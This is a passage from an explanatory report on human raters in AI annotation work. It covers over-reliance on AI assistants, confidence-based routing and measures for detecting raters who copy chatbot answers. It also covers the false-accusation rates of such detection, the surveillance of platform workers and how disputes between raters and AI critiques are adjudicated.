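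Explanations don't reliably help people tell right AI advice from wrong. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations made people follow the AI more often, by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be chance. The share of decisions on which people relied on the AI appropriately still rose by 2 to 4 points. That share combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so an operation that tracked only this measure would conclude that explanations had improved its raters' judgment.

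### Sending uncertain items to people

The Google DeepMind fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues is the most detailed study of reliance among people doing a real rating task. It used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's chatbot Gemini. Three trained fact-checkers labeled each sentence, and their majority verdict became the reference label. The AI fact-checker alone was more accurate (87.7%) than unassisted raters, even when the raters' answers were combined by majority vote (80.6%, or 84.7% according to an appendix).

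The researchers first looked for sentences where human raters could improve on the AI's verdicts. They ran the AI 50 times on each sentence, discarded outputs that failed a format check, and took the majority verdict of the rest. They defined the AI's confidence as the share of these valid runs that agreed with the majority. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of unassisted raters. Using the raters' verdicts on these 280 sentences and the AI's on the rest raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so it might be smaller on new ones.

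Routing by confidence makes reliance scores harder to compare. The AI was wrong on almost 40% of the 280 uncertain sentences but only about 8% of the others. A rater who moves from ordinary to routed work should therefore overrule the assistant much more often, so a drop in their follow rate would be a good sign.

Routing also keeps many of the assistant's mistakes from raters, so reliance measures can't cover them. The reported percentages imply that the assistant was wrong on about 236 sentences. Raters saw about 111 of these, and the other 125 kept the assistant's label. Raters got about 80 of their 280 sentences wrong, so about three fifths of the errors left in the combined labels were on sentences no rater saw.

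### Ten ways to show the same assistant

Next, the researchers tested whether the AI could help people with the uncertain sentences. They divided a new round of raters among ten conditions, one without assistance and nine with different parts of the AI's output. They warned raters in all nine assisted conditions that the information could be misleading. Quotes always came with the search results they were taken from. In the debate condition, raters saw two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

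The table compares each group's accuracy on the 280 sentences with that of unassisted raters. "Better" and "worse" mark statistically significant differences.

| What raters saw | Sentences the AI judged correctly | Sentences the AI misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% right | 61.5% right |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotes | Better (79.3%) | No clear change (64.0%) |
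| Quotes and reasoning | Better | No clear change |
| Quotes, reasoning and confidence | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | Better (86%) | Worse |
| Quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Better (84%) | Worse |
| Debate | No clear change | No clear change |

Raters who saw the quotes, reasoning and verdict gained the most accuracy when the AI was right and lost the most when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy of 69.8% implies that they were right on about 45% of the sentences the AI misjudged, compared with 61.5% for unassisted raters. Because the gains and losses nearly canceled out, their overall accuracy was not significantly different from the unassisted raters' 67.3% and would not have revealed either effect on its own.

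Selected quotes without the AI's conclusions were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy, to 73.3%. With search results alone, accuracy was 68.7%, although those raters took the longest. Debate lowered accuracy to 64.9%, but the drop may have been due to chance. The researchers suspect that raters ignored the debate because there was so much text. The researchers also hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides.

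The evidence for quotes is modest, with a p-value of 0.023. Across nine comparisons, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one would look this strong by luck. The groups that over-relied are also less distinct from the others than they appear in the table, because at least one of the "no clear change" results came close to significance.

Raters who saw only search results and quotes were wrong on 36% of the sentences the AI had misjudged. Those errors would count as over-reliance under the simple formula, although these raters never saw the AI's verdicts and did no worse than unassisted raters. The researchers add that a wrong verdict can come with accurate quotes, so sorting items by the verdict alone doesn't fully separate helpful from misleading assistance.

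Paying for accuracy did not stop over-reliance. In three of the conditions, the researchers offered new groups a bonus equal to an hour's pay for getting at least 80% right. On the sentences the AI had misjudged, unassisted raters scored 67% with the bonus, up from 61% without it, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse than unassisted raters offered the same bonus. Overall accuracy did not change significantly in any of the three conditions.

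Finally, the researchers collected more ratings from people who saw the search results and quotes, and took a majority vote on each uncertain sentence. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences brought accuracy on the full set to 91.3%, up from 89.3%. The researchers acknowledge that practice may explain some of this improvement, because everyone who had taken part before could join this round.

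### Why a reliance score expires

A third round of the experiment supports that suspicion. Jain and colleagues again opened it to the whole pool, including people who had practiced on this task or similar ones for other teams. Unassisted raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round, and on 74.1% of the 280 uncertain sentences, up from 67.3% in the second round.

Although the assistant had not changed, quotes no longer improved accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and the full display, including the verdict and confidence, now lowered it from 74.1% to 70.0%. When the researchers combined majority votes with the AI's verdicts as before, accuracy on the full set was 90.3% with unassisted raters, 90.5% with raters who saw quotes, and 88.9% with raters who saw the full display.

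Raters who are more accurate on their own can also lose more accuracy by following bad advice. The third round doesn't prove that practice caused the change, since people who keep returning to a task may have been better at it from the start. Either way, if an audit finds an assistant helpful or harmless for one group of raters, that result may not hold for the next group, or for the same people several months later.

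Changes to the assistant can also make a score obsolete. Raters in the emissions study caught 82% of simple slips and 31% of definition errors. If an assistant makes equal numbers of each, raters like these have an over-reliance rate of about 44%. If an update then eliminates the slips, the rate rises to 69%, although the raters work as before and the labels have improved.

An operation should therefore store each reliance score with the date, the version of the assistant, how the tool displayed its output, and the rule that decided which items people saw. It should measure reliance again whenever the version, display, or rule changes, and periodically even when nothing obvious has changed, because raters gain experience. There is little research on how often this is necessary. Raees and Papangelis report that most experiments measure reliance on separate decisions and that few follow how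 it develops over time.

### Effort, pay and attitudes

The emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues tested what makes raters accept or reject a suggestion. The researchers randomly varied three things across the 2,784 participants. Half had to enter the correct figure when they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it incorrect. Half saw three wrong suggestions at the start, and the others saw three right ones. Half could win a bonus of £0.75 for finishing in the most accurate tenth. The researchers then scored everyone on seven more tables, four with wrong suggestions and three with right ones.

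Participants rejected fewer suggestions when rejecting one took more work. They accepted more wrong suggestions but rejected fewer correct ones. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the extra work (68% compared with 66%), though the difference disappeared in a statistical model that controlled for participants' characteristics. The paper's abstract presents the extra work as harmful, but it only made participants worse at catching the assistant's mistakes and did not lower their overall accuracy.

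Many rating tools let a rater accept the assistant's verdict with one click but require a written comment to reject it. This is likely to increase over-reliance and reduce under-reliance. An operation could try to even out the effort by asking for a short reason in both cases.

Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions had a meaningful effect. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, but the researchers also suggest that participants were already trying their best and the task was difficult. On one table, only 21% of participants accepted a correct suggestion, because recognizing it as correct required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, which better pay would not teach them.

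Participants averaged 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 seconds on right ones, so the time they spent didn't show when they had met a mistake. People who spent longer on the whole task caught more of the wrong suggestions in the statistical model, but they also rejected more of the right ones.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured. About 1,200 participants had answered six questions about AI and automation a week earlier. Those with more negative views caught more wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct ones. Participants who had skipped the survey performed like those with favorable views.

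Four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, which favors skeptical raters, so the result doesn't show that operations should hire skeptics. Suppose a skeptical rater catches 70% of wrong suggestions and rejects 30% of right ones, while a trusting rater catches 60% and rejects 20%. On the seven tables, the skeptic would be slightly more accurate, at 70% compared with 69%. With an assistant that is right 90% of the time, the skeptic would still score 70%, but the trusting rater would score 78%. Even then, the skeptic's labels would contain fewer of the assistant's mistakes.

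Questionnaires are a poor substitute for watching what raters do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but their answers explained only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

### Keeping and deleting pre-filled comments

Reliance is harder to measure when the assistant writes a critique, because the rater can accept some comments and reject others. In OpenAI's CriticGPT study, contractors mostly kept or deleted the pre-filled comments. According to McAleese and colleagues, their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. The contractors therefore seem to have contributed more by removing bad comments than by finding bugs CriticGPT had missed.

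The share of comments a rater keeps has the same weakness as the follow rate. Suppose an assistant writes 400 comments, of which 300 describe real flaws and 100 are false. One rater deletes 70 false comments and 30 real ones, and another deletes 100 comments at random. Both keep 75% of the comments, but 10% of those the first rater keeps are false, compared with about 25% for the second.

An expert who checks a sample of the comments can replace the single figure with two: the share of false comments the rater deleted, which corresponds to catching wrong verdicts, and the share of real comments the rater deleted, which corresponds to overruling right ones. For the first rater, these are 70% and 10%. A third figure is the share of the assistant's missed flaws that the rater added. Measuring it requires knowing what the assistant missed, which is possible if flaws are planted beforehand. The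 operation also has to save the original and edited versions of every comment a rater changes, since an edit may fix the grammar or reverse the meaning.

### Measuring effort from work logs

All these measures look at what raters submit. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, instead estimate how much of the work a person hands over to an AI tool. If someone completes a task in n steps with the tool, and would have needed m steps without it, then

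offloading score = (m − n) / m.

Suppose a rater checks a sentence in three steps: reading the assistant's critique, opening one source and recording a verdict. Without the assistant, the rater would need ten steps to split the sentence into claims, search for evidence on each and compare the sources. The score is the share of steps the rater avoided, (10 − 3) / 10 = 0.7.

The researchers start with a recording of the person's keystrokes, mouse clicks and screenshots. AI models divide it into steps and identify those that involved an AI tool. A model then replaces each AI-assisted step with the steps an average person would have taken to reach the same goal alone. Human reviewers rated more than 85% of a sample of the replacement steps as plausible.

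To test the score, the researchers had 40 freelance developers build small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools under time pressure, so a valid measure should be higher for the one-hour group. The average offloading score was 0.451 for the one-hour group and 0.308 for the four-hour group (p = 0.018). The share of code that came from AI also differed, at 15% and 5%, but less conclusively (p = 0.072), and the developers' own reports of mental effort hardly differed. Both groups used AI in about the same number of steps, an average of 17 and 18, so counting those steps would have missed the difference.

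A high score doesn't prove over-reliance. The researchers quizzed the developers on how their own applications worked and found only a weak tendency for people with higher scores to understand less (a correlation of −0.145). The correlation strengthened to −0.440 when they left out 11 people who had offloaded a lot and still understood their code well. Some of these people had used AI to learn how to build features they couldn't have built alone. Because the researchers identified this group after seeing the results, the stronger correlation is only suggestive.

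The score is attractive to a labeling operation mainly because it needs no reference labels. It could help detect that raters have stopped opening sources since they got the assistant, even while their scores on gold items stay high. But it doesn't measure accuracy, so a rater who skips seven steps gets the same score whether the verdict they accept is right or wrong. The operation would still need gold items or planted flaws to find out whether skipping steps affected accuracy.

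It would also have to record raters' screens continuously, which is intrusive, and trust a model's guess about how an average person would have worked. An expert who needs only four steps where the average person needs ten would appear to offload much more than they do. The method can't count thinking that leaves no trace on the screen, or detect a rater who photographs the item and asks a chatbot on a phone. Nobody has yet validated it outside programming.

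## Detecting raters who copy AI answers

Raters who copy submit an AI's answer as their own without judging the item, whereas raters who over-rely on the assistant may still read the item. The copied answer may come from the assistant the operation supplied or from an outside chatbot the rater secretly opened, and each source leaves different evidence.

A high follow rate is weak evidence that a rater is copying the supplied assistant, so the operation has to check how the rater responds to gold items that the assistant gets wrong and to false claims planted in critiques. The careful rater in the running example accepts 70% of wrong verdicts, and so has a 17% chance of accepting five out of five, a 3% chance of accepting ten out of ten, and less than a 0.1% chance of accepting 20 out of 20. An operation therefore needs 10 to 20 such items to tell a copier from someone who reads but is easily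 persuaded. Since the rules allow raters to use the assistant, retraining usually makes more sense than dismissal in both cases.

An operation doesn't know whether a rater has consulted an outside chatbot, or which one, but it can examine the labels, the rater's behavior, and the style of any written comments. Gold items help here too, if the operation picks ones that popular chatbots get wrong and people usually get right. Suppose a chatbot makes a certain mistake 90% of the time and honest raters make it 10% of the time. Over five such items, a copier is 729 times as likely as an honest rater to make the mistake exactly four times. If 15% of raters copy, a rater with that result has a 99% chance of being a copier. The five items need to test different points, because an honest rater who has misread one guideline may repeat the same mistake on all of them. The items also go out of date as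 chatbots improve.

### Scoring raters against one another

When nobody knows the right answers, an operation can still compare raters with one another. Peer prediction methods score people by how well their answers predict other people's answers to the same questions. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction in 2005 to reward honest reports that nobody can verify. Their version required knowing in advance how strongly honest answers correlate, but later versions estimate this from many items.

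Simple agreement is a bad score because it can reward a rater who marks everything acceptable. In the earlier example, where 5% of answers are flawed and each rater is right on 90% of both flawed and acceptable answers, two honest raters agree on 82% of items, but a rater who marks everything acceptable agrees with an honest one on 86%. Correlated agreement, a method that Shnayder and colleagues published in 2016, removes this advantage by also comparing labels across different items. It measures how often the rater's label on one item matches a peer's label on another, and subtracts that rate from their rate of agreement on the same item. Honest raters match on 76% of the pairs from different items, so they score 6 percentage points. The rater who marks everything acceptable matches on 86% of them and scores zero.

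This correction, which subtracts how often two raters match on different items from how often they agree on the same item, fails when raters copy a chatbot. Suppose raters judge whether answers are flawed, and half of them are. Honest raters and the chatbot are each right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two honest raters agree on 68% of items and match on 50% of mismatched pairs, so they score 18 points. Two raters who copy the chatbot agree on every item and also match on 50% of mismatched pairs, so they score 50 points.

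### Correcting for what the AI would have answered

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, adapted correlated agreement to deal with copiers. They call AI answers "cheap signals", because they take almost no effort to get and correlate strongly with one another. In their method, the operation gets AI labels too and makes comparisons only among items that received the same one:

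1. Have a chatbot label the items, or a random share of them.
2. Group the items by the chatbot's label, for example into those it called flawed and those it called acceptable.
3. For each of the rater's items in a group, pick a random peer who labeled the same item. Add a point if the two agree.
4. Pick another item that this peer labeled in the same group. Subtract a point if the peer's label there agrees with the rater's label on the first item.
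5. Average the points in each group, then combine the groups according to their size.

On average, the score is

score = Σ_k P(k) × (S_k − D_k),

where P(k) is the share of items that the chatbot gave label k, S_k is how often the rater agrees with peers on the same item in that group, and D_k is how often they agree on different items in it.

With two possible labels, agreeing means giving the same one. With more, the operation can learn from the data which labels go together. For labels h and l in group k, it calculates

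Δ = P(h, l | k) − P(h | k) × P(l | k),

which is how often two raters give that pair of labels to one item, minus how often chance would produce it. Pairs with a positive Δ count as agreement. On a five-point preference scale, a 3 and a 4 might therefore agree.

In the example where everyone is right 80% of the time, 80 of every 100 answers that the chatbot calls flawed really are flawed, and the other 20 are acceptable. An honest rater calls 68 of the 100 flawed, 64 correctly and 4 wrongly. The pattern is symmetric for answers that the chatbot calls acceptable, so the scores are the same.

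| Pair of raters | Agree on the same answer | Agree on different answers in the group | Score | Score without grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest raters | 68% | 56.5% | 11.5 | 18 |
| A copier and an honest rater | 68% | 68% | 0 | 18 |
| Two copiers | 100% | 100% | 0 | 50 |

The copier gives every answer in the group the same label, so comparing it with a peer's label for the same answer or for a different one makes no difference. Honest raters keep a positive score because they can partly tell the 80 flawed answers from the 20 that the chatbot misjudged. The score thus measures how much information raters add to the chatbot's labels.

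### When the correction works

In the table, the copier's labels match the operation's AI labels exactly. In practice, a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so the method needs assumptions about how the AI labels a rater copies relate to the operation's own.

Zhang and colleagues prove two results. The first is that honest work earns the highest score, within a small margin, whatever strategy raters use. This requires that, once the operation's AI label is known, a copier's AI answer gives almost no further information about the true label, and two copiers' answers are almost unrelated. The second result requires only that, within the groups, two honest raters' labels are more closely related than two copied labels, or than a copied label and an honest one. It protects against what the researchers call naive strategies, in which a rater judges some items honestly and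 submits copied or random labels for the rest.

The researchers checked these assumptions by having five language models label each item three times. The two stricter assumptions failed, and even separate runs of the same model remained correlated after the correction. The weaker assumption generally held as long as the rater who copied answers and the annotation operation used the same model. In one dataset, GPT-4's labels were more closely related to a person's labels than two experts' labels were to each other before the correction, but the correction reversed that order.

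If the operation uses the wrong model, copiers can score higher than honest raters. Suppose they copy chatbot A, while the operation groups items by the labels of chatbot B, which is equally accurate but makes independent mistakes. Within B's groups, two copiers' answers match 100% of the time on the same item and 56.5% of the time on different items, so they score 43.5 points. If 15% of raters copy A, the average copier scores 16.3 and the average honest rater 11.5, so the operation would suspect the honest raters. Leading chatbots share many mistakes, so the effect would usually be weaker. Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score with several candidate models and keeping each rater's lowest result. This only helps if the candidates include the copier's model or a similar one.

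Raters can also blend their own judgment with the chatbot's. For example, a rater might form an opinion, look at the chatbot's answer, and report a flaw if either found one. The resulting label contains real human judgment, so it can't be dismissed as a copy. Zhang and colleagues prove that when copied answers stay correlated after the correction, two raters who blend can sometimes score higher than two honest raters. They consider blending impractical for someone who wants to avoid work, which is reasonable for secret copying.

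When an operation supplies an assistant, however, it asks raters to blend the assistant's answers with their own judgment. If half the answers were flawed and the operation grouped the answers by the assistant's verdicts, the careful rater in the running example would score only 1.1 points when paired with a similar rater. Two equally accurate raters who worked alone would score 10.7. A copier scores 0, so the method would barely distinguish the careful assisted rater from someone who reads nothing. The method is better suited to work that raters are supposed to do without AI, including the unassisted arm.

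The method also gets weaker as AI improves. If the chatbot in the table were right 98% of the time instead of 80%, the honest raters' score would drop from 11.5 points to 1.4, because there would be few chatbot mistakes for them to notice. With one comparison per item, an honest rater would need about 120 items for a score of 11.5 to be clearly above zero, but about 6,400 for a score of 1.4. Zhang and colleagues designed the method for tasks that are subjective or where human experts set the standard. They warn that if AI becomes much better than people, any remaining correlation between human labels may reflect shared mistakes.

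### The test with simulated copiers

Real datasets don't record who cheated, so Zhang and colleagues replaced some raters in two existing datasets with simulated cheaters. In the first dataset, people recruited through Prolific compared pairs of chatbot answers on a five-point scale. Two ordinary raters and two experts labeled each of the 10,461 comparisons, and each rater labeled about 180. In the second, Mechanical Turk workers marked whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic.

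Up to 20% of the raters became copiers who submitted GPT-4's label for every item. Up to another 20% picked labels at random, and up to another 20% gave the most common label nine times out of ten. The researchers then used the AUC to measure how well each method separated these cheaters from the remaining, honest raters. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen honest rater scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

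| Method | Preferences | Hateful | Offensive | Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement with peers | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Correlated agreement | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Agreement with peers against the AI's label | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Dawid–Skene model | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Score corrected for AI labels | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The corrected score was much better than the other methods on preferences but only 0.01 or 0.02 better than the next best method on the other three questions. It was also steadier. In the worst tenth of trials on preference data, the other methods had AUCs of 0.45 or less, so they tended to rank cheaters above honest raters, while the corrected score had an AUC of 0.77 at the same point.

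The test favored the new method in one way, because the operation's labels came from the same model that the copiers used. The Dawid–Skene model also works well when there are few copiers, or when each uses a different model, because the copiers' labels then stand out from the majority's. The comparison treats all the original raters as honest, but some may have cheated, which would make every method look worse than it is.

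The operation doesn't need AI labels for every item. In nearly all the cases tested, AI labels for half the items were enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement, and sometimes a fifth was enough. These labels are cheap compared with expert gold labels, and the method requires no information about raters beyond the labels they submit.

### Speed, pasting and style

The best-known early evidence of copying comes from writing tasks, where raters leave more traces. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarize medical abstracts, and estimated that they used AI for 33% to 46% of the summaries. The study had only 46 summaries from 44 people, so the uncertainty was larger than this range suggests. The lower estimate alone could have been anywhere from 20% to 45%.

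In one study, the commercial detector GPTZero recognized only six of ten summaries that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT. The researchers then trained their own detector on summaries of the same abstracts, some written by people before ChatGPT existed and some by ChatGPT. It classified 99% of test examples correctly. Annotation operations could use this approach for written critiques, but they would need text known to be human-written and would have to retrain the detector for each new task and chatbot.

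The researchers also recorded keystrokes and pasting. Workers had pasted text into 41 of the 46 summaries, and many had copied phrases from the abstract, so pasting alone was not a useful sign of cheating. The content of the pasted text was more informative. The detector classified 10 of the 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the abstract as AI-written. It classified all five fully typed summaries as human-written, although someone can also retype a chatbot's answer.

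*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a larger follow-up on Prolific, estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used AI for a similar task. The researchers then randomly divided 720 other workers into nine groups to test ways of preventing it. Without any preventive measures, an estimated 28% of workers used AI. This fell to 16% when the researchers told workers directly not to use AI and either disabled copying and pasting or displayed the abstract as an image. Asking workers to use their own words had little effect.

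These measures have drawbacks. An operation that blocks pasting can no longer use it as evidence of copying. Among summaries that seemed human-written, those by workers told not to use AI kept fewer of the abstract's important keywords. AI-written summaries kept more of these keywords than human ones (40% compared with 31%) but were more alike. A quality check based on keywords would therefore have favored copying, even though copying made the summaries less varied. Veselovsky and colleagues warn against treating all AI use as cheating and note that even using a spellchecker makes the boundary unclear.

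Both studies are from mid-2023, and their authors expected the estimates to become outdated quickly. Chatbots can now read images, so showing the item as a picture does little to stop raters from using them. Both studies also looked at writing tasks, whereas a rater who picks the better of two answers leaves no text to analyze. An operation can then check only how long the rater took and whether they copied the item text, switched to other windows, or opened the sources.

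Timing is useful only at the extremes. At 240 words a minute, two answers totaling 1,200 words take five minutes to read, so a verdict after 20 seconds almost certainly wasn't based on reading both. But the rater may have guessed instead of copying an AI answer. An expert may also fairly reject an answer after its first sentence if that sentence contains a serious error. And a copier who knows about the timer can wait before submitting.

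### How reviewers look for AI use at OpenAI's contractors

Some operations rely on people to recognize AI use. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, contractors who review other contractors' work for OpenAI must not use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because such tools "are not reliable". They must judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue, and must not tell the people under review why they suspect AI, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

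The contractors told Cox that reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation such as too many dashes, and very fast work. Reviewers also post examples in Slack channels and ask whether they are AI. One contractor said "usually the answer is yes," but that is only the group's opinion. The group may never find out who wrote the text, so reviewers can become more confident without becoming more accurate. An operation could test them by mixing in comments of known origin, some written by people under supervision and some by chatbots, and counting how often reviewers flag human writing and how often they miss AI writing.

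Two of the contractors said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One called it the surest way to be removed quickly and said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, though this gives no usable rate. Another contractor admitted to using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had employed two of the contractors, told Cox that it invests heavily in tools and systems to detect misuse, but did not say how often they are wrong.

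A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, said they sometimes picked answers at random or deliberately chose the worst one to sabotage the training. A search for AI-style text would not find such a rater. Peer scores might, because random answers score zero on average, and someone who always reversed their honest judgment in the example above would score −11.5 points. Occasional sabotage is harder to detect because the rater's honest labels raise their average.

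### How many accused raters are innocent

Even a fairly accurate test for copying accuses many innocent people if most raters are honest. Suppose 15% of 1,000 raters copy, and a test flags 80% of copiers and 10% of honest raters. It flags 120 of the 150 copiers and 85 of the 850 honest raters. Of the 205 people flagged, 85 are innocent, or 41%. In general, if p is the share of raters who copy, d the share of copiers the test flags, and f the share of honest raters it flags, the innocent share is

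(1 − p) × f / [p × d + (1 − p) × f].

| Share of raters who copy | Copiers flagged | Honest raters flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 70% |
| 15% | 120 | 85 | 41% |
| 30% | 240 | 70 | 23% |

When fewer raters copy, a larger share of flags are false, so an operation that discourages copying effectively should trust each flag less. Frequent testing also flags more honest raters. If the operation repeated this test every month and the false alarms were independent, it would flag 72% of honest raters at least once in a year.

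The test in this example is also better than the best result on preference data, an AUC of 0.85. If copiers' and honest raters' scores follow bell curves of equal width, that AUC means catching about 57% of copiers while flagging 10% of honest raters. Among 1,000 raters, 150 of them copiers, the test would flag about 86 copiers and 85 honest raters.

Requiring a second piece of evidence helps if it is independent of the first. Suppose the operation gives everyone it flagged another test with the same error rates. If the two tests make independent mistakes, 96 copiers and about 8 or 9 honest raters fail both, so only 8% of those accused are innocent. If both tests instead measure writing style, and half of the honest raters who failed the first also fail the second, about 42 innocent people remain, or 31% of the accused. A rater who writes formal, repetitive English may trigger several style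 clues for the same reason. The advice to judge the overall pattern is sound only when the clues come from different sources, such as labels and timing.

Relabeling requires less certainty than dismissal. If the operation set aside the work of all 205 flagged raters, copiers would make up 3.8% of those who remained, down from 15%. It would also lose a tenth of the honest work, which might be acceptable for an important dataset. Dismissing the same 205 people would cost 85 honest workers their income. An operation can therefore redo the suspicious labels right away and investigate the raters before deciding whether to keep them.

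### Appeals

Investigators can't rely on workers to admit using AI. In the Prolific follow-up, strict checks flagged 31 workers who had finished impossibly fast or pasted leftover text from ChatGPT's website. Only 11 admitted using AI. The other 20 may have lied or been wrongly flagged, and investigators can't tell which from their answers.

A fairer test is to have the rater judge new items in a supervised session and explain the verdicts, which gives them a chance to show that they can do the work. If a rater usually scores 90% on gold items, and that reflects their true accuracy, they would get 12 or fewer of 20 comparable items right less than once in a thousand times. A score that low therefore suggests copying, though harder items or nerves could also explain it. A good score doesn't rule out copying, because a skilled rater who copies to save time may do just as well alone.

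Keeping the evidence secret makes appeals difficult. A rater told only that their work lacks authenticity can't explain that they finished quickly because they had seen a similar item before, or that they pasted from their own notes. OpenAI's reviewers have a reason for secrecy, since copiers would learn from the evidence what to avoid. An operation could instead tell the rater which items are in question and the general type of evidence, such as timing, without revealing the threshold. Someone other than the original reviewer should then decide the appeal.

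### The cost of monitoring raters

Recording what raters do can settle some of these disputes, but it also intrudes on their privacy. On October 27, 2026, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, with authorities in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. Scale AI's platform Outlier pays people to train and test AI systems, and it has more than 900,000 freelance workers, according to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*.

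*Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the complaints concern advertising and analytics trackers on workers' devices, repeated face checks by the verification company Persona, and workers' requests for their own data that Scale AI allegedly never answered. *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing a Reuters report, describes up to 19 trackers, with keystrokes and mouse movements recorded every few seconds. Researchers at DiPLab, a group that studies platform work, found that the records could be turned into a video replay of a work session.

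Scale AI calls the claims unfounded and says it discloses its practices and contributors consent to them. No regulator had ruled on the complaints when Rijo reported on them. Sending page details to TikTok, LinkedIn or Facebook, as the complaints allege, would not help catch copiers, because it would not show whether a rater had judged an item.

Outlier also has a separate tool for monitoring raters' screens, which its own notice describes. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that on monitored projects the tool captures the screen about once a minute and sometimes records video. The images can include other tabs, notifications and personal content. Automated detections can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single capture. Workers who refuse monitoring can't do paid sessions on those projects. Outlier says it uses verification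 and monitoring to prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential material and pay people accurately.

One screenshot a minute is enough to catch habitual copying on the same computer. If a rater has a chatbot on the screen for ten seconds per item, each visit has a one-in-six chance of being captured. Over 30 items, the chance of at least one capture is more than 99%. But a screenshot of a chatbot doesn't prove copying, because the rater may have been asking about something else. Screenshots also reduce honest raters' privacy, and the raters most determined to cheat can avoid detection by using a chatbot on a phone.

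How long an operation keeps its records also affects appeals. According to Popular AI, Scale AI deletes ordinary captures after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation. This limits the intrusion, but a rater accused a month after doing the work may find that the images that could have cleared them are gone. If operations answered raters' requests for personal data, which the complaints accuse Scale AI of failing to do, raters could check the evidence while it still exists.

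An operation can reduce monitoring by first checking the labels it already has. It can use peer scores and gold items to decide whose work needs a closer look, and ask only those raters for a supervised session. This wouldn't catch every copier, but most raters could work without anyone recording their screens.

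## Settling disagreements between a rater and a critique

When a rater's verdict conflicts with the assistant's critique, someone can be asked to adjudicate. Adjudication is an efficient way to correct labels because disputed items are much more likely to be wrong than undisputed ones. But reviewing only disputes is a poor way to count errors, because adjudicators never see the mistakes that the rater and the critique share.

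### What the two sides disagree about

The most obvious conflict arises when the critique lists a flaw and the rater denies it. Either the rater missed something or the assistant invented the flaw, and an adjudicator can't tell which from the tone of the comment. McAleese and colleagues published a CriticGPT critique of a short encryption program in which the two main comments both confidently warn of a security risk. They note that at least one comment in the critique describes a bug that doesn't exist.

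The reverse conflict occurs when the rater reports a flaw that the critique omits. It is easier to overlook because there is no comment for the rater to reject, so an operation has to compare the rater's list of flaws with the critique's to find it. The omission isn't evidence that the answer is sound, but raters can invent flaws too, so someone should check the ones they add.

Sometimes a rater and a critique identify the same flaw but differ on how much it matters. In another published example, CriticGPT reviewed a program that was supposed to open files only from one folder. It correctly flagged that a folder with a similar name could get past the check. It also warned of "unintended vulnerabilities" because the program opened files only for reading. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated such issues.

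Adjudication tends to leave differences of degree unresolved. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) used two AI models to decide whether each of 800 claims from peer reviews was supported by the paper under review, and a person settled the models' disagreements. Two trained annotators then labeled 300 of the claims by hand. Their labels differed from the earlier ones on 29 claims, and 20 of those differences were only about whether support was partial. In only three cases, one side found clear support and the other found none.

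Factual claims can be as hard to settle as opinions. In the same project, the two models disagreed on 41% of the factual claims and 38% of the subjective ones. The researchers say this happens because checking a claim such as "the paper does not compare against this method" means finding one specific fact in a long manuscript, and two models that retrieve different passages reach different conclusions.

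An operation should record the type of each dispute. If most are about missed flaws, raters may need more time or training. Frequent disputes about severity suggest that the guidelines don't define the boundaries between severity levels.

### Choosing a procedure

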